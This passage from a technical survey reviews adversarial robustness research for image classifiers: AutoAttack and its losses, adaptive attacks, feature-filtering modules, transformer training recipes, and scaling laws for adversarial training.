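By 2020, every group was choosing its own loss, step size and number of restarts, which made results hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove these choices. They trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and add that most papers tried only attacks of one kind. AutoAttack combines four:

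1. APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
2. APGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

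The first three attacks take 100 steps per run. APGD starts with long steps to explore the allowed range, then shortens them to refine the result. Its initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the range, and it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then.

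The new loss solves a problem of scale. Suppose a network gives the scores 5, 4 and 1, with the true class first. Its probability for the true class is 72%, and cross-entropy has a useful gradient. Now multiply all the scores by 100. The network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

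$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the true class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss equals −1/4 before and after the multiplication. It is positive only when the network is wrong. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class score with the target class's score and slightly changes the denominator.

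Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. The attack's loss mattered more than its step size. Averaged over 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, accuracy under cross-entropy attacks was 54.8% with the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% with APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 48.5%, a 5.5-point drop that is larger than a gain of three or four points from a new layer.

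The vanishing gradient would not have distorted the tests by Xie and colleagues, because a targeted attack raises the probability of a class that starts near zero, where cross-entropy has a large gradient. The more important difference is that AutoAttack counts any error as a success. Its nine targets are also the most likely wrong classes, which on ImageNet will often be the near-duplicates of the true class that random targets avoid. A network that keeps 7.5% accuracy under the attack used by Qin and colleagues would presumably score about as low under AutoAttack at the same ε.

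### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs the same way on every network. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

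*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice among existing attacks by searching for better combinations of AutoAttack's components. RobustBench lists the best known accuracy of each defence beside its AutoAttack result, which leaves room for results from stronger attacks.

An adaptive attack would probably do less further damage to a denoising network than to many other defences. Adaptive attacks often succeed because a defence contains a random step or one without a usable gradient, and a non-local block has neither. PGD already computes its gradients through the block. An attacker could still try to exploit the structure of the filter, for example by maximising the change in the filtered features at the end of each stage, or by favouring perturbations that push many positions in the same direction, since averaging does not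 remove those. If the denoising network lost its lead under such an attack while the plain network's accuracy hardly changed, that would be good evidence that the original gain depended on the choice of attack.

### Whole curves instead of one ε

The most recent work questions the habit of testing at a single ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, share the concern of Dong and colleagues that a ranking at one limit may not hold at another. They use attacks that look for the smallest change d(x) that makes the network misclassify image x. One set of these distances gives the robust accuracy at every ε:

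$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

If the smallest harmful changes to four images are 1, 3, 6 and 20 levels, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 2/255, 50% at 4/255 and 25% at 16/255.

Scionis and colleagues run several attacks on each image and record the smallest distance at which any of them succeeds. To choose the attacks, they start with none and repeatedly add the run that most improves the result per query (one forward or backward pass). They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, their L-infinity combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

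The margins are small. On a scale where 100% matches the combined result of all available attacks run at full length, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 networks, and the new combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. AutoAttack is evidently still a good test for L-infinity attacks, although the scale doesn't measure what an attack outside the pool would find.

The choice of ε made a larger difference. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking as ε varied. But Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the usual reference value of ε, so networks that were ahead at that value mostly stayed ahead at larger ones.

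Their ten ImageNet networks do not include a denoising network, but the method would suit the question well. At 16/255, at least 86% of the images provide no evidence about the block's effect, because both networks fail on them. Measuring smallest distances would use nearly every image that both networks classify correctly without an attack. If the block helps, most of these images should have larger distances on the denoising network than on the plain one, and even 1,000 images could be enough to show the difference. Determining whether the block caused it would still require several training runs of each network.

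## Later comparisons of network architectures under adversarial training

The 2018 experiments left two possible explanations for the denoising block's gain of about three points. The block may filter the attacker's noise out of the features, or it may just be an efficient way to enlarge a network that underfits. Later designs help decide between them. If filtering helps, other ways of filtering or selecting features should also raise robust accuracy, and the gains should hold under AutoAttack. If capacity matters more, architectural changes that don't filter features should do as well or better.

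### Keeping only the largest values

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output y and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the number of values in the layer. The rule makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer outputs 5, 4.01, 4.00 and 1, and k = 2. The two largest values pass and the other two become zero. If the attacker raises the third value by 0.02, it displaces the second. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −3, its output drops by about 24. The gradient before the change doesn't show this drop, because the third value was set to zero.

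Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps to make adversarial examples hard to find, though not necessarily to remove them. They prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input very probably change the set of winners, so the gradient is informative only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8/255 and changed only the activation function, which adds no weights and hardly any computation. With adversarial training, the lowest accuracy across their attacks rose from 43.6% with ReLU to 50.7% with the new activation function, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.9%.

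Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the released version of the adversarially trained network, which had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. Ordinary PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance, because the loss jumped up and down between steps. So at each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

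This result is far worse than the ReLU network's. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial training works only if the training attack reliably finds adversarial examples, and the new rule had stopped that attack from working. A well-matched control does not correct for a test attack that fails for the same reason. The non-local filter does not have this flaw because its weights change smoothly with the features.

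### Reweighting channels

Other designs keep the activation function unchanged and reweight the channels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared channel activations near the end of a network on clean and attacked images. In networks without adversarial training, attacked images produced larger activations and spread them more evenly, including over redundant channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but attacked images still activated some of the redundant channels.

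Their module, CAS, has three steps:

1. Average each channel over all positions in the feature map.
2. Predict the class from these averages with a small linear classifier, trained along with the network.
3. Multiply each channel by the weight that this classifier gives it for the true class (in training) or the predicted class (in testing).

A channel that carries little information about the class gets a small weight, which nearly removes it. The third step is the weak point, because an attacker who makes the small classifier choose the wrong class also makes the module strengthen the channels that support that class. *CIFS* (2021) describes a related module that adjusts channels according to their relevance to the prediction.

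Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object that the harmful activations still contain useful information. Their module, FSR, separates robust from non-robust activations, then adjusts and keeps the non-robust ones. They report improvements of up to 8.57%, but many of their gains are much smaller. In their supplementary results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FSR raised the worst result across their attacks by 0.5 points with PGD training and 1.0 with TRADES, but it lowered the TRADES network's clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

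None of these figures comes from AutoAttack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, reran these modules with the modules' official code and tested them with AutoAttack. They also included three other recent designs. FPCM (2023) adjusts the high-frequency and low-frequency parts of the features, EMFF (2025) estimates how uncertain the features are in several layers and refines them accordingly, and FTA2C (2026) extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and attacked images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after PGD-10 training, with their own module, A3, in the last row.

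| Module | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12 | 44.28 | 48.18 |
| CAS | 50.02 | 43.40 | 46.62 |
| CIFS | 51.30 | 43.65 | 46.59 |
| FSR | 51.45 | 45.92 | 48.80 |
| FPCM | 49.92 | 46.14 | 47.36 |
| EMFF | 51.04 | 45.84 | 49.10 |
| FTA2C | 52.03 | 45.42 | 48.10 |
| A3 | 58.66 | 47.28 | 51.62 |

All seven modules raise accuracy under PGD-20 on the smaller network, but CAS and CIFS lower it under AutoAttack. On the larger network, only FSR, EMFF and A3 have higher accuracy than the plain network under AutoAttack. With 10,000 test images, a difference between two such networks is unlikely to be sampling error if it is at least about 1.4 points. By that standard, A3 is the only module that clearly helps on both networks, and CAS and CIFS clearly hurt on the larger one. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty,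 and the table has no error bars.

The modules also differ in size. A3 adds 2.4% to the ResNet-18's 11.17 million parameters and FSR adds 11%, while FTA2C nearly doubles the parameter count and uses 31% more computation, with a gain of 1.1 points. A plain network enlarged to the same size would have been a useful control for FTA2C.

Changes to the training method improve robustness as much as most of these modules do. Replacing plain PGD training with TRADES raised the unmodified ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 46.98%, a larger gain than any module except A3 achieved. FSR added only 0.5 points on top of TRADES, and EMFF added 0.15. In the benchmark that Pan lists, averaging the weights of a PGD-trained network improved accuracy by about twice as much as A3 did from almost the same baseline, though that setup may differ in other ways.

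### What the newest filter adds at test time

A3 deserves a closer look, because its experiments separate the effect of a filter on training from its effect at test time. The module learns to mark some channels with a mask m, which is close to 1 for marked channels and 0 for the rest. It then adds up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the marked ones (s₂), and computes

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

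It multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the activations add up to 1,000 and the marked channels account for 100 of that, f is 0.67, so the marked channels keep 33% of their strength and the others keep 67%.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the features by using the same scaling to increase activations instead of reducing them. One extra loss term penalises the network when the reduced version of an attacked image has a higher loss than the amplified version. Another brings the scores for clean and attacked images closer together, as logit pairing did, and pushes them away from the amplified scores.

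Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The C&W attack works on the gap between class scores.

| Attack | Plain ResNet-18 | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96 | 57.78 | 62.43 |
| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 51.56 | 58.66 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 48.87 | 57.01 |
| C&W | 48.19 | 51.62 | 52.33 |
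| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 46.72 | 47.28 |

Switching the filter on adds 8.1 points under PGD-100 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack and 0.7 under C&W, so it mostly protects against attacks that use cross-entropy. Of the 3.0 points gained under AutoAttack, 2.4 remain with the filter off and must come from how the filter and the extra losses shaped the other weights in training. Without the first of the two loss terms, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.41%, so most of the gain depends on that term.

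A plausible reason cross-entropy attacks do badly here is that the module makes the network less confident. In wrong predictions under PGD-100, the network with the module had an average confidence of 44%, compared with 64% for the plain network. With lower confidence, a cross-entropy attack can more easily settle on a change that raises the scores of several wrong classes without lifting any of them above the true one.

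Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 does not rely on gradient masking, because accuracy falls with more attack steps and larger ε, and because the gradient-free part of AutoAttack is weaker than the white-box parts. Popovic and colleagues had warned that passing such checks is not sufficient. The module passes every check, for example, but most of its large PGD gain disappears under a different loss.

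The position of the module also has an erratic effect. On the ResNet-18, placing it after the first of the four blocks gave 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, after the third 44.8%, and after the third and fourth together 36.9%. On the larger network, a module after the first block lowered accuracy to 42.6%, almost six points below the plain network. These swings suggest that a single result for a new module is weak evidence about filtering in general. On Tiny-ImageNet, A3 was usually ahead, but with the larger network EMFF beat it under both TRADES and MART.

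Another recent design adds noise to the features and hopes to undo the attack that way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks make the feature means and standard deviations of different images more alike. Their module replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel with randomly shifted values, and rebuilds the features from them:

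$$\hat z=\hat\sigma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\hat\mu$$

The method draws new values around the old ones, and the size of the random shifts depends on how much the images in the batch differ. Its reported robust accuracy under the C&W attack is 50% to 80% for networks that otherwise collapse.

The module designers' own derivation, however, shows that the rebuilt feature equals the attacked feature on average, so the module adds noise around the attacked feature and does not move it back toward the clean one. A simpler explanation for the C&W result is that, as Tramèr and colleagues note, this attack looks for the smallest change that works. It therefore ends very close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can return the image to its correct class. An attack that uses the whole allowed range ends farther past the boundary, which fits the very limited gain that the designers acknowledge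 under AutoAttack.

None of these comparisons includes the 2018 denoising block, so they test only the general idea of filtering features. They also use small images and ε = 8/255, and a ResNet may underfit less in that setting than on ImageNet at ε = 16/255.

### Smooth activations, proportions and stems

The changes in this group do not filter features, and some have produced larger gains. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced ReLU with smooth functions of a similar shape. With ReLU, a small step by the attacker or the weight update can change the gradient abruptly. With a smooth function, each gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so the attacks used in training are stronger and the weight updates make better use of them. This is the opposite of k-winners-take-all, which added jumps to hide adversarial examples.

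On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a smooth activation function raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a long PGD attack from 33.0% to 42.3%, and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The network had the same layers and needed no extra computation, so its size cannot explain the result. The robustness gain is almost three times that of the denoising block, though it was measured at a much smaller ε.

AutoAttack results suggest a more modest effect. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) lists a ResNet-50 with GELU, another smooth activation, at 35.5% under AutoAttack at the same ε. For attacks with a Euclidean limit of 3.0, it lists a ResNet-50 with ReLU at 34.84% and one with GELU at 35.60%, whose clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher. The two networks come from different groups with different recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the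 activation. Smooth activations have still become common in robust networks because they take almost no extra effort.

The balance between a network's depth and width also matters. The number of weights in a convolution from C channels to C channels is proportional to C², so doubling a network's width adds about as many weights as quadrupling its depth. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how to divide a given amount of computation between depth and width, and also redesigned the residual block. Their networks reached 61.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without additional data, outperforming comparable wide ResNets with about half the parameters. A larger parameter count therefore cannot explain the improvement, but the result does not separate the effect of the new proportions from that of the new block.

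Transformers and some newer convolutional networks first process an image with a patch stem, which cuts it into separate squares and applies one linear map to each. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that both families of network became more robust when the patch stem was replaced with a convolutional stem, which uses several small convolutions with overlapping windows. The change affects only the first few layers and adds little to the size of a large network.

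Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, combined several of these choices: a preferred range of depth and width, a convolutional stem, smooth activations, and a small unit that reweights channels according to their averages. That unit resembles CAS but does not use class labels. They report gains of 1 to 3 points under AutoAttack on the CIFAR datasets and 4 to 9 on ImageNet.

The same principles made much less difference at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, where they raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gain of 38 images out of 10,000. The standard error of that difference is about 0.64 points if the two tests are treated as independent, so the improvement could easily be chance. Architecture may matter less once a very large network has trained on a great deal of data, but one pair of results cannot establish that.

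### Vision transformers and the effect of the recipe

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through layers of self-attention. The non-local filter is a form of self-attention, so a transformer is a rough test of running something like the denoising operation throughout a network instead of at the end of four stages.

An earlier study cited by Debenedetti and colleagues found that a small transformer, DeiT-S, only matched a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with both at about 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the training recipe had limited the transformer's robustness. Researchers usually train transformers with a small weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and heavy data augmentation, which blends pairs of images, pastes patches of one image into another, erases random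 areas and applies strong random distortions.

Debenedetti and colleagues replaced this with a lighter recipe. Training raises ε gradually over the first ten epochs, uses only cropping, flipping and slight colour changes, and has ten times as much weight decay. On a transformer called XCiT-S12, each change added to AutoAttack accuracy:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
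| Usual recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| With gradual ε | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| With more weight decay as well | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Lighter augmentation alone adds 9.4 points of robust accuracy and barely changes clean accuracy. In ordinary training, the heavy recipe gives the same network 1.6 points more clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the attack already makes training hard enough, and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity the network needs to resist it. They also found that, throughout training, short attacks were more effective against the network under the light recipe, so it trained on harder examples.

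Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, seem to contradict this, but the disagreement is narrow. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they found that the two augmentations that combine images, Mixup and CutMix, made a transformer more robust, while RandAugment, which applies strong random distortions, was harmful. In the experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, Mixup alone lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 for RandAugment alone and 3.8 for all four heavy augmentations together.

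The initial weights also differed. Mo and colleagues started with transformers pre-trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs and trained them adversarially on small datasets, where a large network overfits more easily. Pre-training raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points. A transformer trained from random weights underfitted badly, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Pre-training on a version of ImageNet with 14 million images brought no further benefit.

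Training details such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient used in each weight update, can matter as much as a new layer. Without clipping, two of the three transformers that Mo and colleagues tried stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. With clipping, those two reached 47% to 48% under AutoAttack. The third, Swin-B, trained successfully either way.

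The number of attack steps used in training can also distort comparisons between model sizes. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained the larger XCiT-L12 against a one-step attack, it reached 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the 45.2% of a network half its size. Training against a two-step attack raised this to 47.6%. The one-step version had scored higher than the smaller network under PGD-10, a weaker test, so PGD-10 alone would have hidden the problem.

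### Whether attention is responsible

Debenedetti and colleagues used both recipes to train four ImageNet networks of similar size that combine information across an image in different ways. DeiT-S uses ordinary self-attention between positions. XCiT-S12 computes attention between channels and adds convolutions to connect neighbouring patches. PoolFormer-M12 replaces attention with a plain average over neighbouring positions, much like the mean filter in the denoising experiments. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers, but no attention. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 4/255 and billions of operations per image.

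| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation | Usual recipe (%) | Light recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 | 4.61 | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 4.82 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | 3.22 | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 4.50 | Training failed | 44.44 |

Changing the training recipe reverses the ranking. With the usual recipe, the averaging network is the best of the three that trained successfully and XCiT is the worst. With the light recipe, XCiT is seven points ahead of the averaging network. Using the same recipe for every network is therefore not enough for a fair comparison of architectures, because the recipe may favor one network over another. The 2018 comparison may have the same problem, since it used one recipe for both the plain and denoising networks, though those networks were far more alike than these.

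Under the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T is the most robust of the four. It has slightly more parameters than XCiT-S12 but needs less computation, and its 2.7-point lead over XCiT-S12 is larger than the roughly 1.9 points that sampling error on 5,000 images could plausibly produce. Debenedetti and colleagues had also tuned the recipe on a small XCiT, which if anything favored the transformer. So a network of this size can match or beat transformers without attention.

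Attention may still help. DeiT-S beats PoolFormer-M12 by 3.2 points with the same number of parameters, which fits the 2018 finding that non-local filters do better than local averages. However, DeiT-S takes 43% more computation, and PoolFormer was trained with the smaller weight decay because the larger one made its training unstable. XCiT's attention uses the covariance between channels, as the dot-product form of the denoising block does. XCiT beats DeiT-S by 3.9 points, but its convolutions may account for some or all of that difference.

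Mo and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks differently, and their results depend heavily on the dataset. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 49.02 | 61.00 |
| Swin-Ti (transformer) | 27.5 | 43.98 | 71.80 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 | 51.33 | 62.00 |
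| Swin-S (transformer) | 48.8 | 44.88 | 73.80 |

The transformers are 5 to 6 points behind the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 12 ahead on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues suggest that transformers need larger images. But they trained the transformers with their new recipe and the convolutional networks with a default one, so the lead on Imagenette may come partly from the difference in training. The new recipe also used pre-training on ImageNet, which contains Imagenette's training photographs. On the full ImageNet dataset, the transformer Swin-B had 38.6% AutoAttack accuracy and a WideResNet-50-2 had 38.1%, although Swin-B was almost six points more accurate on clean images.

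More recent networks are much more robust, and the best of them are close to each other in robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four robust ImageNet networks with human judgements. All four were trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255, and their accuracies are for the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
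|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | No | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Yes | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The ResNet-101 is hard to compare with the other three models because it is the smallest and had a shorter training schedule with a different optimiser. The other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation, and their high accuracy suggests that heavy augmentation is not always harmful in adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for about a third as long, and a longer run may give a model more time to learn from varied images.

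ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the most closely matched pair, with nearly the same number of parameters and the same general type of training. Swin-L is 2.2 points ahead, but with 1,000 images the 95% margin on that difference is about ±4.3 points, so attention could add several points at this size or none. The two networks without attention differ by 17.9 points.

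## Scaling studies and the largest adversarial training runs

The 17.9-point gap between ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L combines the effects of network size, training and design. Scaling studies measure how robust accuracy changes as networks, training sets and the amount of computation grow. They also help show how large the three or four points credited to the denoising block are by comparison.

### A formula for robustness on CIFAR-10

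Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They used PGD-10 and the TRADES loss to train WideResNets (residual networks with extra channels) of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used synthetic ones from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Taking fewer steps gives worse images, so they could vary the quality of the data as well as the amount. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their seven generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million images, and a network saw nearly every image only once.

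They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their constants filled in, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor. They also shrink the second term, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

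A second fit estimates accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as about 1.2575 − 0.7496L, where L is the loss. Together, the two fits give the accuracy that a network would approach as its size and training data grow without limit.

| FID of the training images | Floor of the loss | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70 |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76 |
| 1.65 (best generator) | 0.56 | 84 |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90 |

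The plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report is in the last row and assumes perfect synthetic images. With the best generator they had, the same formula levels off at about 84%.

### Splitting a computing budget

One training run takes about C = 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The constant is much larger because this kind of adversarial training needs as much computation per image as 27 forward passes, and because a convolution uses each weight at many positions.

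For a fixed budget, a larger network means fewer training images. Substituting D = C/(7822N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the best split. If α and β are the exponents of N and D, and A and B′ the numerators of the first two terms, the condition is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more images. If the left side were larger, it would pay to move some of the budget from data to the network. Solving for N and D gives

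$$N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}=C^{0.49},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}=C^{0.51}$$

so a hundred times the compute should go into a network about ten times as large, trained on about ten times as many images.

An earlier record network on CIFAR-10 had 267 million parameters and processed about 100 million images in training. For the same training compute, the formula gives an optimum of about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction with a 79-million-parameter network, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older one. The difference is within sampling error on 10,000 images, but the new network takes less than a third of the compute to run. The exact split between parameters and images matters little near the optimum, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more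 training compute to reach the same loss.

"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" trained its largest model, with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and some original CIFAR-10 images. The model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

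That run is a fair test of the formula because it took about six times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit. For the run's model size and data, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.70, or 73.6% accuracy under PGD-40. AutoAttack accuracy tends to be about a point lower, so the formula implies roughly 72.6% under AutoAttack, one point below the actual result. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

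The scaling law fits poorly for the worst generator, which has an FID of 35.54. The fit also excludes networks with under 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks did worse than predicted. Including them barely changes the constants.

Extrapolating from their fit, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ operations, about four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to their formula, the best use of this compute would be to train a network of 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, all of perfect quality.

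The estimate is also very sensitive to the target accuracy. The part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.117, so ten times the compute removes only 24% of it. Going from 88% to 89% accuracy would take about 1,200 times the compute. With the rounded constants, accuracy is 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and 89.8% with unlimited compute, both below the human figure of 90.46%. "Matching" people therefore means coming within a couple of points of their accuracy, and a slightly different definition would change the compute budget by orders of magnitude.

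The floor is also uncertain. Another formula from the same study, which allows for overfitting to low-quality data, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with a single loss function, and other kinds of networks might have a different floor.

The slow rate of improvement is better supported than the height of the plateau, because it is visible within the range of the runs. Near the record network, ten times the compute adds only about 2.4 points. An architectural change that added three points there would match the gain from using about 20 times the compute, so gains of the size claimed for the denoising block are substantial if they hold at scale.

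### Images that no longer match their labels

A floor above zero would make sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team and GPT-4 each label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

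This is the basis for the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. In a stricter count, the researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog.

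Some of the human error was unrelated to the attack. On the clean versions of the same images, the participants scored about 25 points higher but still misclassified roughly one in nine. This suggests that about a third of their 9.5% error comes from images that people misread anyway. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at human vision might fool people more often, so 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. There were only three participants, all from the team, so the close match between this figure and the formula's plateau is weak support for either.

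L-infinity benchmarks are scored as if no change within the limit alters the correct label. At 8/255 on 32×32 images, this is evidently false for several per cent of images, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target. Removing all 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%, but the gap stays at 17 points, so invalid images do not explain why networks lag behind people.

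Removing a fixed list of invalid images would not work for long, because attacks produce different images for each network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often, so invalid images probably become more common as networks improve. Invalid images should matter less when comparing two similar networks, such as a ResNet-152 with and without denoising blocks, since they lower both scores. The study also makes it more plausible that attacks of 16/255 change what some ImageNet photographs show, as Qin and colleagues suspected, although these larger images may behave differently.

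### Adversarial training on a billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, studied scaling on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with transformers of up to a billion parameters. (Cihang Xie is again among the authors.) Their method, AdvXL, has two stages:

1. Pre-train for a long time on images shrunk to 112×112 or 84×84, with one or two PGD steps.
2. Fine-tune for a short time on full-size images, with three PGD steps.

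Shrinking an image from 224×224 to 112×112 leaves a quarter as many patches, so processing it takes about a quarter of the computation. For a small transformer, ViT-B/16, pre-training on the smaller images gave 52.5% accuracy under PGD-20 after fine-tuning, compared with 54.5% for pre-training at full size. Masking three quarters of each image saves as much computation but gave lower accuracy, between 46.5% and 49.3%.

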